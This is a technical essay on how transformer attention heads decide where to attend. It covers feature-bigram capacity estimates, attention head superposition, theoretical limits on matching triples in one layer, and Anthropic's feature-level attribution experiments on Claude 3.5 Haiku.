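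A rule that the two positions don't satisfy should contribute 0. Suppose one feature is present at each position and neither appears in any rule. The first bracket is then an accidental overlap of about 1/64. The vector $R\,d_j$ has length $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, so its accidental overlap with the key is about 5.7/64, which equals $1/\sqrt{128}$. Multiplied together, the two give an error of $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{resid}}\, d_{\text{head}}}$, or about 1/724. These errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of rules:

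$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{|B|}{d_{\text{resid}}\; d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The noise reaches 1, the same size as the signal, when the number of rules reaches $d_{\text{resid}} \times d_{\text{head}}$. This is 524,288 rules, compared with 128 for the exact method.

| Number of rules | Typical noise in a score |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.016 |
| 5,243 | 0.10 |
| 32,768 | 0.25 |
| 524,288 | 1.00 |

The bottom row ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and a head with that many rules couldn't distinguish a satisfied rule from a chance match. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 query-key pairs. If a score above 0.5 counts as a match and the noise follows a bell curve, noise of 0.25 produces around 11,000 false matches, while noise of 0.10 produces fewer than one on average. The logarithmic factors arise because the noise has to be lower when there are more pairs to check. About 5,000 rules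 is a fairer figure for this head than 524,288, and is still some 40 times what the exact method allows.

Even that figure assumes only one feature at each position. With $\kappa_q$ features at the query and $\kappa_k$ at the key, the noise grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa_q \kappa_k}$. With ten features on each side, the noise is ten times larger, and the head can hold only about 52 rules before it passes 0.10. This head would do better without the random projection, storing 128 rules directly with noise of about 0.03. jake_mendel describes the algorithms as "hand constructed with their asymptotic efficiency in mind", meaning how they scale as models get very large, and doesn't guarantee that they perform well at any particular size.

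The number of rules that can share a feature is also limited. If the query has feature $i$, the first bracket is 1 instead of 1/64 for every rule that starts with $i$, so each of those rules contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt{128}$ even when its key feature is absent. With 128 rules for the same query feature, the errors add up to about 1.

Better constructions could improve the constants, but there is reason to doubt that they could change the growth rate much, because a list of arbitrary rules takes a certain amount of information to write down. With 100,000 features there are 10 billion possible pairs, and specifying 524,288 of them takes about 8 million bits. The head has about a million weights in its QK circuit, so each would have to store about 8 bits. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) similarly concludes that a neural network's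 parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes. It proves that, for a broad class of problems that includes logical operations on pairs of inputs, computing $m$ features takes at least on the order of $m \log m$ parameters. The paper doesn't study attention scores, so its result supports the analogy more than the exact bound.

### Families of rules and copy-checking heads

The information argument applies only to arbitrary lists. If the rules follow a pattern, they take less information to specify, and one head can check many more of them.

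Blocks are the simplest pattern. Each of the head's 128 outer products could link a group of 362 query features with a group of 362 key features, with a rule for every combination. That gives about 131,000 rules per block and almost 17 million for the whole head, and the noise on unrelated pairs is still only about as large as the signal. However, the head treats all combinations within a block alike. It can implement "any of these verbs attends to any of these nouns", but it can't make an exception for one verb and one noun without using more of its rank.

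A single linear map can cover a family of rules that pair each feature with its own partner. Suppose a matrix $M$ rotates the direction for each married person into the direction for that person's spouse. A head with $W_{QK} = M^\top R$ will attend from any person to their spouse, because $M$ maps the query person's direction to the spouse's direction, which the head matches against the key. The head doesn't store each couple separately, so the number of couples it can handle depends only on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into the space, which can grow exponentially with the dimension. Real models probably don't represent spouses this neatly, but they do contain some approximately linear relations, such as the one between athletes and their sports.

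When $M$ is the identity, every feature is its own partner, the head's matrix is $R$, and the score is roughly the number of features the query and key share. This is a copy-checking head, which attends to keys that resemble the query. In the 128-dimensional example, each pair of unrelated features adds an error of about 0.09. If both positions have ten features, the errors come to about 0.9. Two positions that share all ten features score close to 10, well above the error, but a single shared feature adds only 1 and could easily be missed. The head is therefore much better at finding near-duplicates than at finding one shared property.

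Such a head can be described either as a long list of rules of the form "if feature $i$ is at the query, attend to keys with feature $i$" or as a single comparison of two vectors. The first description suggests how training might produce the head. Each time training adds an identity rule, it adds $d_i d_i^\top$ to the matrix. After $m$ such rules, and with suitable rescaling, the off-diagonal entries are about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, or 0.01 after 10,000 rules, while the diagonal entries are close to 1. A head that has learned enough separate rules would therefore end up with the matrix for comparing any two vectors, including ones with features it has no rule for. This is a conjecture about training, and no experiment has tested it yet.

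The list of rules would mislead a researcher who took it as complete, because it wouldn't predict how the head behaves on those other features. Franco and Crovella found that a repeated-token head in GPT-2 small uses many singular directions, which fits the comparison description better. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. It does a similar comparison, using information that an earlier head has moved.

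Some useful rules require two features together at the key, such as being a first name and being the subject of its sentence. A score that adds up feature pairs can't require both. If each feature contributes one half, a key with only one of them still scores 0.5. The conjunction must therefore already exist as a feature, but the model computes each key without access to the later token that will query it, so it can't compute only the conjunctions relevant to that token. One suggested solution is that an MLP layer can make the conjunctions of all pairs of features readable at once, with small errors, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. A later query could then select the relevant one. The feature pair still sets the score, but much of the computation goes into making the conjunction feature beforehand.

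### Whether a head needs to count

The construction is designed to produce scores that count satisfied rules, but a head's output depends on the attention weights, and softmax gives disproportionate weight to the highest scores. A reader of the proposal objected that models rarely need an accurate count. The reader suspected that softmax acts like an argmax in practice, picking out the few keys with the highest scores, so errors among the rest don't matter. The reader had not tested this, but showed how much it could reduce the resources needed for a head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token.

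An attention head can match identical tokens using only two dimensions, whatever the size of the vocabulary. In this construction, the $n$ vocabulary entries lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, and each entry uses the same point for its query and its key. The score between two entries is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they are the same entry. If the head multiplies all its scores by a large enough number, the matching token gets nearly all the attention. With a third dimension, the head can also give the token at the start of the text a score just below 1 before scaling, so that attention goes there when there is no match.

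This requires extreme precision. For 50,000 entries, neighbours on the circle score 0.999999992 against each other, which a 32-bit number would round to 1. The head would also have to multiply its scores by about a billion to separate neighbours from exact matches. The reader had explicitly set precision aside because the point was that the number of dimensions need not grow with the number of rules.

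jake_mendel replied that the argmax was not the real disagreement, since the feature construction also works best when softmax behaves that way. If only the winner matters, errors in the scores need to be somewhat less than 1 instead of close to 0, but in the general construction this changes only the logarithmic factor. And a head that should attend equally to several matching tokens still needs their scores to be very close to each other.

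According to the reply, the circle works because its features are mutually exclusive: each position contains exactly one token, so exactly one token-identity feature is present. Suppose instead that a query has two features, one at 0 degrees on the circle and one at 90 degrees. Their sum has length 1.41 and points to 45 degrees. A key whose only feature is at 45 degrees then scores 1.41 and gets more attention than a key whose only feature is at 0 degrees, which scores 1, even though only the second key shares a feature with the query. To avoid this, the overlap between any two features has to stay below about one divided by the number of features that can be present at once, so the directions must again be nearly perpendicular.

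The main issue in the exchange is therefore the difference between token-identity features and contextual features. A head that compares only token identities needs very few dimensions. A head that responds to contextual features needs more, because several of them can be present at one token. A model could reserve a small part of the residual stream for identities and use the low-dimensional method there, but as jake_mendel points out, training would have to produce that arrangement specifically.

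How closely softmax resembles an argmax depends on the gap between scores and on the number of keys. If one key beats $n - 1$ equal competitors by a gap of $\Delta$, its weight is

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

A single satisfied rule produces a gap of 1, which gives the winner only 0.3% of the attention when there are 1,000 keys. Multiplying the scores by 10 widens the gap to 10 and raises the winner's share to 96%, but with 100,000 keys the same gap gives it only 18%. *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* argues that a trained network's attention must eventually spread out as the number of keys grows, even in a task as simple as finding the largest key. There is also very informal evidence about typical heads from the forum thread *Is the output of the softmax in a single transformer*, where someone recalled that the largest weight in most heads is well below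 90%. If that is right, an argmax describes some heads but approximates others poorly.

Counting also becomes less important when features are rare. If 10 of 100,000 features are present at each position, independently, even a list of 524,288 rules produces an average of only 0.005 satisfied rules per pair of positions. Apart from noise, scores are then almost always 0 or 1, so the head in effect checks whether any rule holds. When features are more common, several rules can hold at once, and a sharp softmax sends all the attention to whichever key satisfies the most, which may or may not be useful to the model.

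### The OV circuit reads only the key

Another reader raised a problem that noise calculations don't capture. The QK circuit may be able to check thousands of rules, but the OV circuit doesn't use the query when it copies information from the attended token. If one key feature appears in rules with many different query features, the head will copy the same information whichever rule matched. This is the "keep … in bay" problem with features in place of tokens.

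How much it matters depends on the rules. With 5,243 arbitrary rules spread over 100,000 features, few key features appear in more than one rule. With 524,288 rules, each key feature appears in about five, and in the block construction each appears in at least 362. A later MLP could correct some of this by combining the query token's own features with what the head copied, but an attention-only model has no MLP to do so.

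Jermyn, Olah and Henighan built a toy model around this limitation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences of tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. In these skip-trigrams, which they called OV-incoherent, several different tokens had to attend back to the same earlier token, and the right prediction depended on which of them was attending. For example, if token 0 appeared earlier, token 1 should lead to token 4, but token 2 should lead to token 5. No single head can do both without errors, because its output from token 0 is the same in both cases.

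When the data contained more of these incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, training spread each one over at least two heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan compared this to features sharing dimensions and called it attention head superposition. They warned against interpreting a head in isolation, since part of a circuit can mislead without the rest.

At that point they did not know what algorithm the model had learned. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that they had worked it out in a simpler model. Two heads can implement a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams without error. The first head always attends from the current token to itself and predicts as though token 0 had appeared earlier. If the text contains token 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to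 the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, cancelling it.

| Earlier text | Current token | First head | Second head | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains token 0 | 1 | Raises token 4 | Writes nothing | Token 4 raised |
| Contains token 0 | 2 | Raises token 5 | Writes nothing | Token 5 raised |
| No token 0 | 1 | Raises token 4 | Lowers token 4 | No effect |
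| No token 0 | 2 | Raises token 5 | Lowers token 5 | No effect |

Trained models didn't divide the work this cleanly, and each head handled some of the skip-trigrams. Still, after working out the algorithm, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that superposition was the best description. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that they changed their minds because the heads had separate jobs, which looked more like building a complex feature out of simple ones than like cramming many features into too few heads. The paper then builds a different two-head model whose heads rank tokens in order of preference.

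The second head also shows that, even in a model this small, the features of two tokens aren't enough to determine the attention weight between them. Suppose its scores are 20 for token 0, 10 for a key that matches the current token, and 0 for everything else. The score from token 1 to itself is then 10 in every text. But its weight is over 99% in a short text without token 0 and below 0.01% when token 0 is present, even though the features at the two positions are the same. The algorithm works only because a third token can lower that weight.

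Anthropic's researchers kept looking for genuine superposition among heads. In a later toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research journal, they generated data with five sparse attention heads and trained a model with fewer heads to imitate the result. The original heads were spread across the trained ones in geometric arrangements much like those of features in superposition. A 2025 update in the same journal reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in real language models, along with attention behaviour spread over several layers. It also found that the number of dimensions used by features' OV circuits ranged continuously from one, as in a skip-trigram, to many, as in wholesale copying.

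*Gated Attention Blocks* tried to undo the sharing by training a modified attention layer to reproduce the original layer's behaviour with as few active heads as possible. On several sets of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, each representation ended up in a single modified head. This makes a cleaner description possible for toy data, but it doesn't settle whether the original model used superposition or an algorithm like the one with two heads.

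### What the models assume away

Elhage and colleagues call leaving out the MLPs "a very dramatic simplification of the transformer architecture". They also left position out of the main derivation, largely because the competing ways of handling it "would complicate our equations". A few of the heads they found nevertheless attended mainly based on relative position. The feature-bigram construction doesn't represent distance either, so a rule applies equally to the previous token and to one a thousand tokens back.

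The noise calculation depends on boolean features with random, independent directions, but real features vary in strength and cluster. Because the score is bilinear, one very active feature can outweigh several satisfied rules. Layer normalization also distorts the count of satisfied rules, because each one adds less to the score when more features are active at the key.

jake_mendel does not expect trained networks to contain the construction as written. "Rather, neural networks probably do a messier thing", he wrote, one that might be substantially more efficient, and he declined to predict how large the errors would be in a model of a given size. He and his co-authors also doubted that boolean features could describe more than part of what a model computes.

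The feature-bigram construction also does not specify where its features come from. It takes as input whatever features earlier layers have produced at each position. Its capacity would be the same whether those features came from the two tokens or from a paragraph before them.

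## The case that the surrounding text settles attention

By the time a head compares two tokens, earlier layers may already have combined information from a whole paragraph, and the comparison may be the least interesting part of the process. This argument comes mostly from people who build feature explanations, as a reservation about their own tools, and nobody seems to defend it as a rival theory. For example, Kamath and colleagues list the gap between scores and attention patterns as a limitation of QK attribution.

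Together, the reservations support the view that the surrounding text settles attention. An attention weight depends on every score in its row, which makes it depend on the whole text up to the query, so a rule about two tokens cannot determine it. Many useful conditions also involve three or more tokens, such as "attend to A only if C occurs elsewhere", and one layer's score cannot express them because its formula has no term for C. The model must therefore evaluate these conditions before the score or in the softmax, and a list of feature pairs records the result of that computation without explaining it.

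The softmax can handle some of these conditions by itself. A first-layer head can implement the rule "attend to A unless C occurs" by giving C a high score, which lowers A's weight. It can't implement "attend to A only if C occurs" because, position aside, adding a token never raises A's weight. Replacing a filler word with C can raise A's weight, but with 1,000 equally scored fillers the gain is at most about 0.1% of its value. For the "only if" rule, information about C must first be added to the query or the key.

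### Matching pairs and matching triples

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, turned the difference between two tokens and three into a pair of theorems. Their text is a sequence of $N$ whole numbers, and sums wrap around at $M$, as on a clock. For each position $i$, the model has to output 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\begin{aligned}
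\text{Match2:}\quad & \text{some } j \text{ has } x_i + x_j = 0 \pmod M\\
\text{Match3:}\quad & \text{some } j_1, j_2 \text{ have } x_i + x_{j_1} + x_{j_2} = 0 \pmod M
\end{aligned}$$

With $M = 10$, the text 3, 4, 7 contains a matching pair, 3 and 7. The text 2, 3, 5 is a matching triple, but 2, 3, 1 is not.

In these theorems, only the model's attention is limited. It has $H$ heads, $m$-dimensional queries, keys and values, and $p$ bits for each number. The MLPs can compute any function of a single position's vector, and there is no mask, so every position can attend to every other.

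For pairs, one head with $m = 3$ is enough at any length, provided that $M$ grows no faster than a power of $N$ and $p$ is on the order of $\log M$. The construction is close to the circle that finds repeated tokens. Each number has an angle on the circle, and the key uses the mirror image of that angle, so the score is

$$s_{ij} = c\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (x_i + x_j)}{M}\right)$$

In the text 3, 4, 7, the query at 3 scores $c$ against the 7, $-0.31c$ against the 4 and $-0.81c$ against the 3 itself. When $c$ is very large, the softmax gives almost no weight to numbers that aren't exact matches. The third dimension is for a blank token at the end of the text, which scores $c$ against every query and has a value of zero. If there is no match, the blank token gets nearly all the attention and the head outputs roughly 0. If there is one match, it splits the attention about equally with the blank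 token and the output is about one half, which an MLP can easily distinguish from 0.

For triples, there is a constant $a > 0$ such that, for all sufficiently large $N$ and any $M \ge N + 1$, no one-layer transformer computes Match3 on every input if

$$m\,p\,H \le \frac{a N}{\log\log N}$$

Since $\log\log N$ hardly grows at all, the layer has to grow almost in proportion to the text.

The 2 gets the same score against the 3 in both texts above, although the two numbers belong to a matching triple only in the first, so a single score can't detect a triple. The theorem shows that the rest of the layer can't make up for this efficiently, even with many heads and an MLP of unlimited power.

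### Why one layer falls short

The proof relies on communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to answer a question about data they hold separately. In one such problem, Alice and Bob each have a string of $n$ bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 in the same position. Yao proved in 1979 that with any deterministic method, they must exchange at least $n$ bits in the worst case.

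Sanford and colleagues rewrite this problem as an instance of Match3. The text opens with 0, Alice writes the first half of the rest, and Bob writes the second half. With seven numbers and $M = 10$, Alice has 2, 3 and 4 available, and Bob has their complements 8, 7 and 6. Each of them writes the number for a place if their bit there is 1, and writes 1 if their bit is 0. Alice's string 101 becomes 2, 1, 4 and Bob's 011 becomes 1, 7, 6, so the text is 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6. The opening 0 belongs to a triple, with 4 and 6, because both strings have a 1 in the third place. (The three positions have to be different, which the formula leaves unstated. Otherwise 0 + 0 + 0 would always count.)

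Suppose a small one-layer transformer could compute Match3. Alice and Bob both know its weights and the opening 0, so each can compute that token's scores against their own half of the text. For each head, Alice sends Bob her part of the softmax denominator, and he adds his and returns the total. She then sends her part of the weighted average of the values, a list of $m$ numbers. Bob adds his part, runs the final MLP and reads off the answer. They exchange on the order of $mpH \log\log N$ bits to solve a problem that requires $(N-1)/2$ bits, which gives the bound.

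A head therefore reduces Alice's half, however long it is, to $m$ numbers and a total. Her tokens enter that sum without any information about Bob's, so the sum can't show which of her tokens have a partner.

The theorem describes how $mpH$ must grow with the length of the text but doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't show that any existing layer is too small. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads of 128 dimensions in each layer and reads up to 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits per number, its $mpH$ is 128 × 16 × 96 = 196,608, which is 96 times the maximum text length.

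Later papers have extended the same technique to other tasks. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) proves the one-layer bound for matching any fixed number of tokens from three upwards, though the constant shrinks exponentially as that number grows. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) derives a similar bound for finding the most frequent token, a task that depends on the whole text. Number puzzles are somewhat artificial, so the bound in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) is a useful addition. The task is to find a node's only child in a graph written as a list of edges, and the size of a one-layer model must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges.

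Sanford and colleagues also showed that changing the score removes the difficulty. They defined a third-order head, which scores each query against pairs of keys, and proved that one such head with five dimensions computes Match3. However, the head must compute a softmax over $N^2$ pairs for every query. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compared trained models using standard attention, third-order attention and triangle multiplication, a method that stores a vector for every pair of tokens. In shallow models, triangle multiplication did best on Match3 even with matched computing budgets, so scoring triples was not the only factor that mattered. Every architecture performed poorly when training data was very scarce.

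### What a second layer changes

Two layers with one head each can solve the inputs from the proof, and the size of the heads does not have to grow with the text. Take 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6 again. The first layer runs the pair construction at every position. The 4 and the 6 find each other, and the layer writes a feature at both that stands for "the complement is present". The 2 finds no 8 and gets no such feature. In the second layer, the opening 0 attends to any later position that has the feature. (In a language model, which masks later tokens, the 6 would have to look back at the 4, and the 0 would have to come last.)

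A researcher who ran QK attribution on the second layer would find a single, easily labeled feature pair behind the attention from 0 to 4. That pair would explain the score correctly and completely, but the explanation would leave out the search for the 6, which is the hard part of the task and took place one layer earlier.

Kamath and colleagues found something similar in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. The heads that picked out the right option responded to "correct answer" features at its tokens, and those features depend on the question as well as the option. The researchers traced them partly to features for the end of the war, at "1945" and in the question, but the SAE's errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

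Extra structure in the text can also make triples easier to find. If two of the three numbers are always neighbours, two layers with one three-dimensional head each are enough. The first layer adds each number to the next, and the second looks for a pair among the sums. If all three numbers lie within $K$ positions of each other, one layer can gather the whole window with a head whose dimension grows roughly with $K$, and its MLP can then check for triples. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language usually offers clues of this kind, since a subject, a verb and an object tend to be close together, and that language models probably don't need to match triples without them. If so, the limits of a single layer matter less in practice than the theorem might suggest. But both constructions still do the work involving the third number outside the score.

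For triples without any clues, Sanford and colleagues conjecture that depth doesn't help much either, and that with $D$ layers, $mpHD$ would have to grow as some power of $N$. They argue informally that a head can bring in information about only around $mp$ further tokens, so after $D$ layers a position holds information about at most $mpHD$ of them. If one matching triple is placed at random, the chance that any position holds information about two of its members is at most about $3(e \cdot mpHD)^2/N$, which is small when $mpHD$ is well below $\sqrt{N}$. The best construction they give for standard attention checks pairs in batches and needs $mD$ on the order of $N^2$, so even if the conjecture is true, a wide gap remains between the lower bound and this construction.

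A proof for more than one layer will probably need a different method. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that, for any division of $N$ input bits into equal halves, some small two-layer transformer computes a function for which Alice and Bob must exchange at least $N/2$ bits. The argument therefore fails at the second layer, because a small model no longer guarantees a short exchange. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids this problem with a new communication model that has many players and several rounds, but applies it to function composition, where each lookup starts from the result of the last. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* still describes multi-layer bounds for matching as conjectural. The theory therefore firmly supports the claim about one layer, but establishes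 little about what a deep model can't do.

### Graded quantities and mixed heuristics

One reader of the skip feature-bigram proposal, which uses boolean features, guessed in a comment that most computations in language models are closer to continuous than to boolean. The reader had not studied bigram circuits or induction heads in detail, but had the impression that neither occurs cleanly in real models. According to the reader, induction heads do many other things, and even on induction tasks they often seem to follow heuristics that take meaning into account. The authors, who had raised the same doubt, replied that they wanted to extend the work in that direction.

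Kamath and colleagues have since found heads that fit the description. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that copy the name attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the text instead has "Aunt Mary Sue" and stops at the second "Mary", the attention score rises both because "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key and because aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions interact with each other. They call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

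This counts against treating a head as a list of rules, but it is compatible with feature pairs, since a bilinear score takes activations of any strength and adds up as many heuristics as the head has. It also means the surrounding text can affect attention in another way, by strengthening or weakening a feature without switching it on or off. Predicting the score would then require knowing how strongly each feature is active, not just which features are present.

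### What passes through the two vectors

People who favour feature explanations answer most of this by pointing out that, position aside, the text can change a score only through the two residual streams. If a distant word C raises the score of A, then C has changed the residual stream at one of the two positions, and a good enough dictionary would show that change as a feature. Feature pairs can also explain how the weights depend on other tokens, because they can explain those tokens' scores, and a full row of scores determines the weights. Kamath and colleagues compute positive and negative attributions at every position, but they still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. They expect their method to extend to models with rotary embeddings.

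The hard part of the computation sometimes happens in the attention score itself rather than earlier. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found heads that compared colour features at the query with banana features at the key. They saw no clear evidence that the model had first worked out the banana's colour and then checked it against the stated one.

The reply is sound for vectors, where it follows from the architecture. It is weaker for features, because C's trace may lie in the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. And where earlier heads did the work, explaining the feature at the key means explaining why those heads attended where they did, and so on back to the first layer. Both sides can agree on all of this and still expect different answers to four questions of fact, each of which may vary by head and by model:

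1. How much of a score comes from a few feature pairs that people can interpret, and how much from thousands of small terms and reconstruction error?

2. If someone keeps the two tokens and rewrites the text around them, how many of the features that drive the score survive? The more that do, the better the narrow view, on which token identity is enough, holds up.

3. How often does a head shift its attention because another key's score went up, while the score of the original pair stayed the same?

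4. How much does a score change when the features stay fixed and only the distance between the tokens changes?

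## Feature explanations tested on single prompts

Kamath and colleagues tested feature explanations of attention on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one text at a time. For each text, they found the heads that mattered for the model's answer and listed the feature pairs behind those heads' scores. In most cases they then changed a feature by hand to see whether the attention and the answer changed too.

### What frozen attention patterns hid

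Anthropic's earlier method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025, draws an attribution graph for a single text. The nodes are features, and each edge shows how much one feature raised or lowered the activation of another in a later layer. The features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input.

Such a number is well defined only if the second feature responds linearly to the first. Attention makes the response nonlinear, because a change in the residual stream alters both the attention weights and the content the heads copy. Anthropic's researchers therefore froze the attention patterns, which let them compute every edge exactly.

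However, the graph doesn't explain any of the attention it relies on. For the "Aunt Sally" text, this left out the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question, the graph had an edge from the letter "B" to the output "B" but didn't explain why the model picked that letter. Kamath and colleagues write that on many prompts the missing information made the graphs useless, because the choice of where to attend was the main thing to explain.

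### Finding the heads that matter

A model has far too many heads to inspect them all for every text. To narrow the search, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which divide an edge of the graph among the heads that carried it. Take a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activation $a_s$ at position $k$, and a target feature with direction $v_t$ and activation $a_t$ at position $q$, one layer later. The loading of head $h$ is

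$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{qk}$$

The bracket measures how far the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and the last factor is the attention weight. If the activations are 2 and 1.5 and the bracket is 0.5, the loading is 1.2 for a head that gives the source token 80% of its attention and 0.03 for an otherwise identical head that gives it 2%.

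This works only across a single layer. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the distance. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can go through any one of the 12 heads or none in each layer, which makes 371,293 routes. Using SAE features at every layer avoids this growth because each edge spans only one layer. But attributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or apply only to the text under study.

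Head loadings also miss heads that mattered because they did not attend to the source token, since a head's loading is close to zero when its attention weight on that token is. To find such a head, a researcher has to compare two texts, as Kamath's team did with a question about bananas.

### Copying a name

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the team selected the roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the final "Aunt". These heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test the latter, the researchers scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they entered the selected heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the token unchanged, so the name could still be copied. Without those features in the QK circuits, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead,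 so the effect must have come through attention.

The researchers guessed that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start attending to it, which would explain why they needed to steer so many heads. They call this compensation the "hydra head" effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. This fits the guess, though they left a closer study for later.

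Such compensation would be another way for attention to depend on more than two tokens. A head that copies "Sally" changes the residual stream at the final "Aunt", and a later head can respond when that change is missing. Disabling one head while letting the others adjust can therefore make that head look less important than it is.

The selected heads work only if "Sally" already carries the information that it is an aunt's name. A different group of heads supplies it by attending from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. Their scores came mostly from "first name" features at the query and "title preceding name" features at the key, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This pair alone doesn't determine which title the heads attend to if the text contains several. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter here, but they left it out of the analysis.

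The "Aunt Mary Sue" text, where the model has to continue the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", shows that one head can make more than one comparison at once:

| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | Strong | Weak |
| **Query: "name of aunt or uncle"** | Weak | Strong |

The rows containing the two strong entries are not multiples of each other, as they would be if a single direction in the head produced both. The table therefore has a rank of at least 2, and the head combines at least two independent comparisons. Other terms also added to the score, including the interaction between the query-side bias and general name features at the key.

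Luger and colleagues later found a head in the same model that makes this sort of match by sound. At the end of "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" earlier in the text. The main pair of features was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line on the query side and a line break after an "ee" sound on the key side. The head then copied the line break as it would have copied a repeated word, so only its QK circuit involved rhyme.

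### An opposite in French

Haiku completes `Le contraire de "petit" est "` ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The earlier attribution graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and Anthropic's researchers suspected that "opposite heads" made the switch. They couldn't check this or explain what would determine when such heads act.

The edges came from a small number of heads, according to the head loadings. These heads' attention scores depended on several features, including "opposite" features at the query and "adjective" features at the key. The query token is only a quotation mark, so its "opposite" features must come from earlier in the sentence, presumably from "contraire".

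When the researchers steered the "opposite" features down, "grand" became much less likely. The model began to predict "petit" itself and French words with similar meanings, such as "peu" and "faible", so it was still producing French words about smallness and had lost only the reversal. Steering the "adjective" features down had a similar but smaller effect.

Models other than Haiku also have opposite heads. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads in models of various sizes and architectures that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". The post identifies these heads from their OV circuits, so it supports the idea that they exist but doesn't explain what makes them attend.

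### Choosing between options

The multiple-choice question about the end of World War II ends with an opening bracket, and Haiku answers "B", the letter for 1945. Before they could test it, Anthropic's researchers guessed that the model would copy the letter "B" onto the "1945" token and mark that token as the correct answer. A head at the final bracket would then find the marked token and retrieve the letter, which later heads would use to attend to the "B" token itself.

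The QK attributions fit the central step. "Correct answer" features at the key interacted with both the query-side bias and the query features that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". These heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

To test this, the team steered the "correct answer" features down on the tokens of option B, from "1945" up to the start of "1865". In two further versions, they also steered the features up on the tokens of option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the features, so the team could make it choose a particular wrong option by marking that option as correct. This is stronger evidence than an experiment that only removes something, because damage to almost any useful part of a model can spoil its answer.

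An earlier study of multiple-choice answers, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), used activation patching instead of a feature dictionary. Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another, and the study used it to locate the vectors that contain the information needed for the right answer. This kind of patching finds where information is, and a feature pair adds a description of what the head is comparing.

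### Agreement and disagreement

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues traced the "Yes" back to a "correct answer" feature, and from there to a "plausible properties of things" feature. They traced the "No" back to a feature for false statements about equalities, and then to one for "discordant statements".

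Both chains led to the word "banana". The features there were mostly general noun features, with some for bananas. They differed a little between the two texts, but the differences didn't explain the opposite conclusions. A graph with frozen attention would have stopped at this point, leaving the opposite conclusions unexplained.

The difference was in the heads. One group, which the researchers named concordance heads, carried the information when the colour fitted, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it when the colour did not fit. Both compared a colour at the query with the banana at the key, but with opposite signs:

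| Colour at the query | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raised | Lowered |
| Red | Lowered | Raised |

An OV circuit takes input only from the attended token, in this case "banana", so it cannot check the colour. The result of the check is encoded in which heads attend to "banana". Attention itself therefore produces the information the model needs, whereas in the earlier cases it selected a token that already contained that information.

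The team then steered the query side of both groups in the yellow version, raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" even with moderate steering. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the two groups of heads moved in opposite directions, each as its feature pairs predict.

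In other experiments, scaling up the output of a single head from either group was enough to reverse the answer, and using several heads strengthened the effect. The concordance heads had to be scaled up more to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". The researchers suggest that a statement may need to pass several checks to count as correct, while failing one can be enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 just because the answer is far too large.

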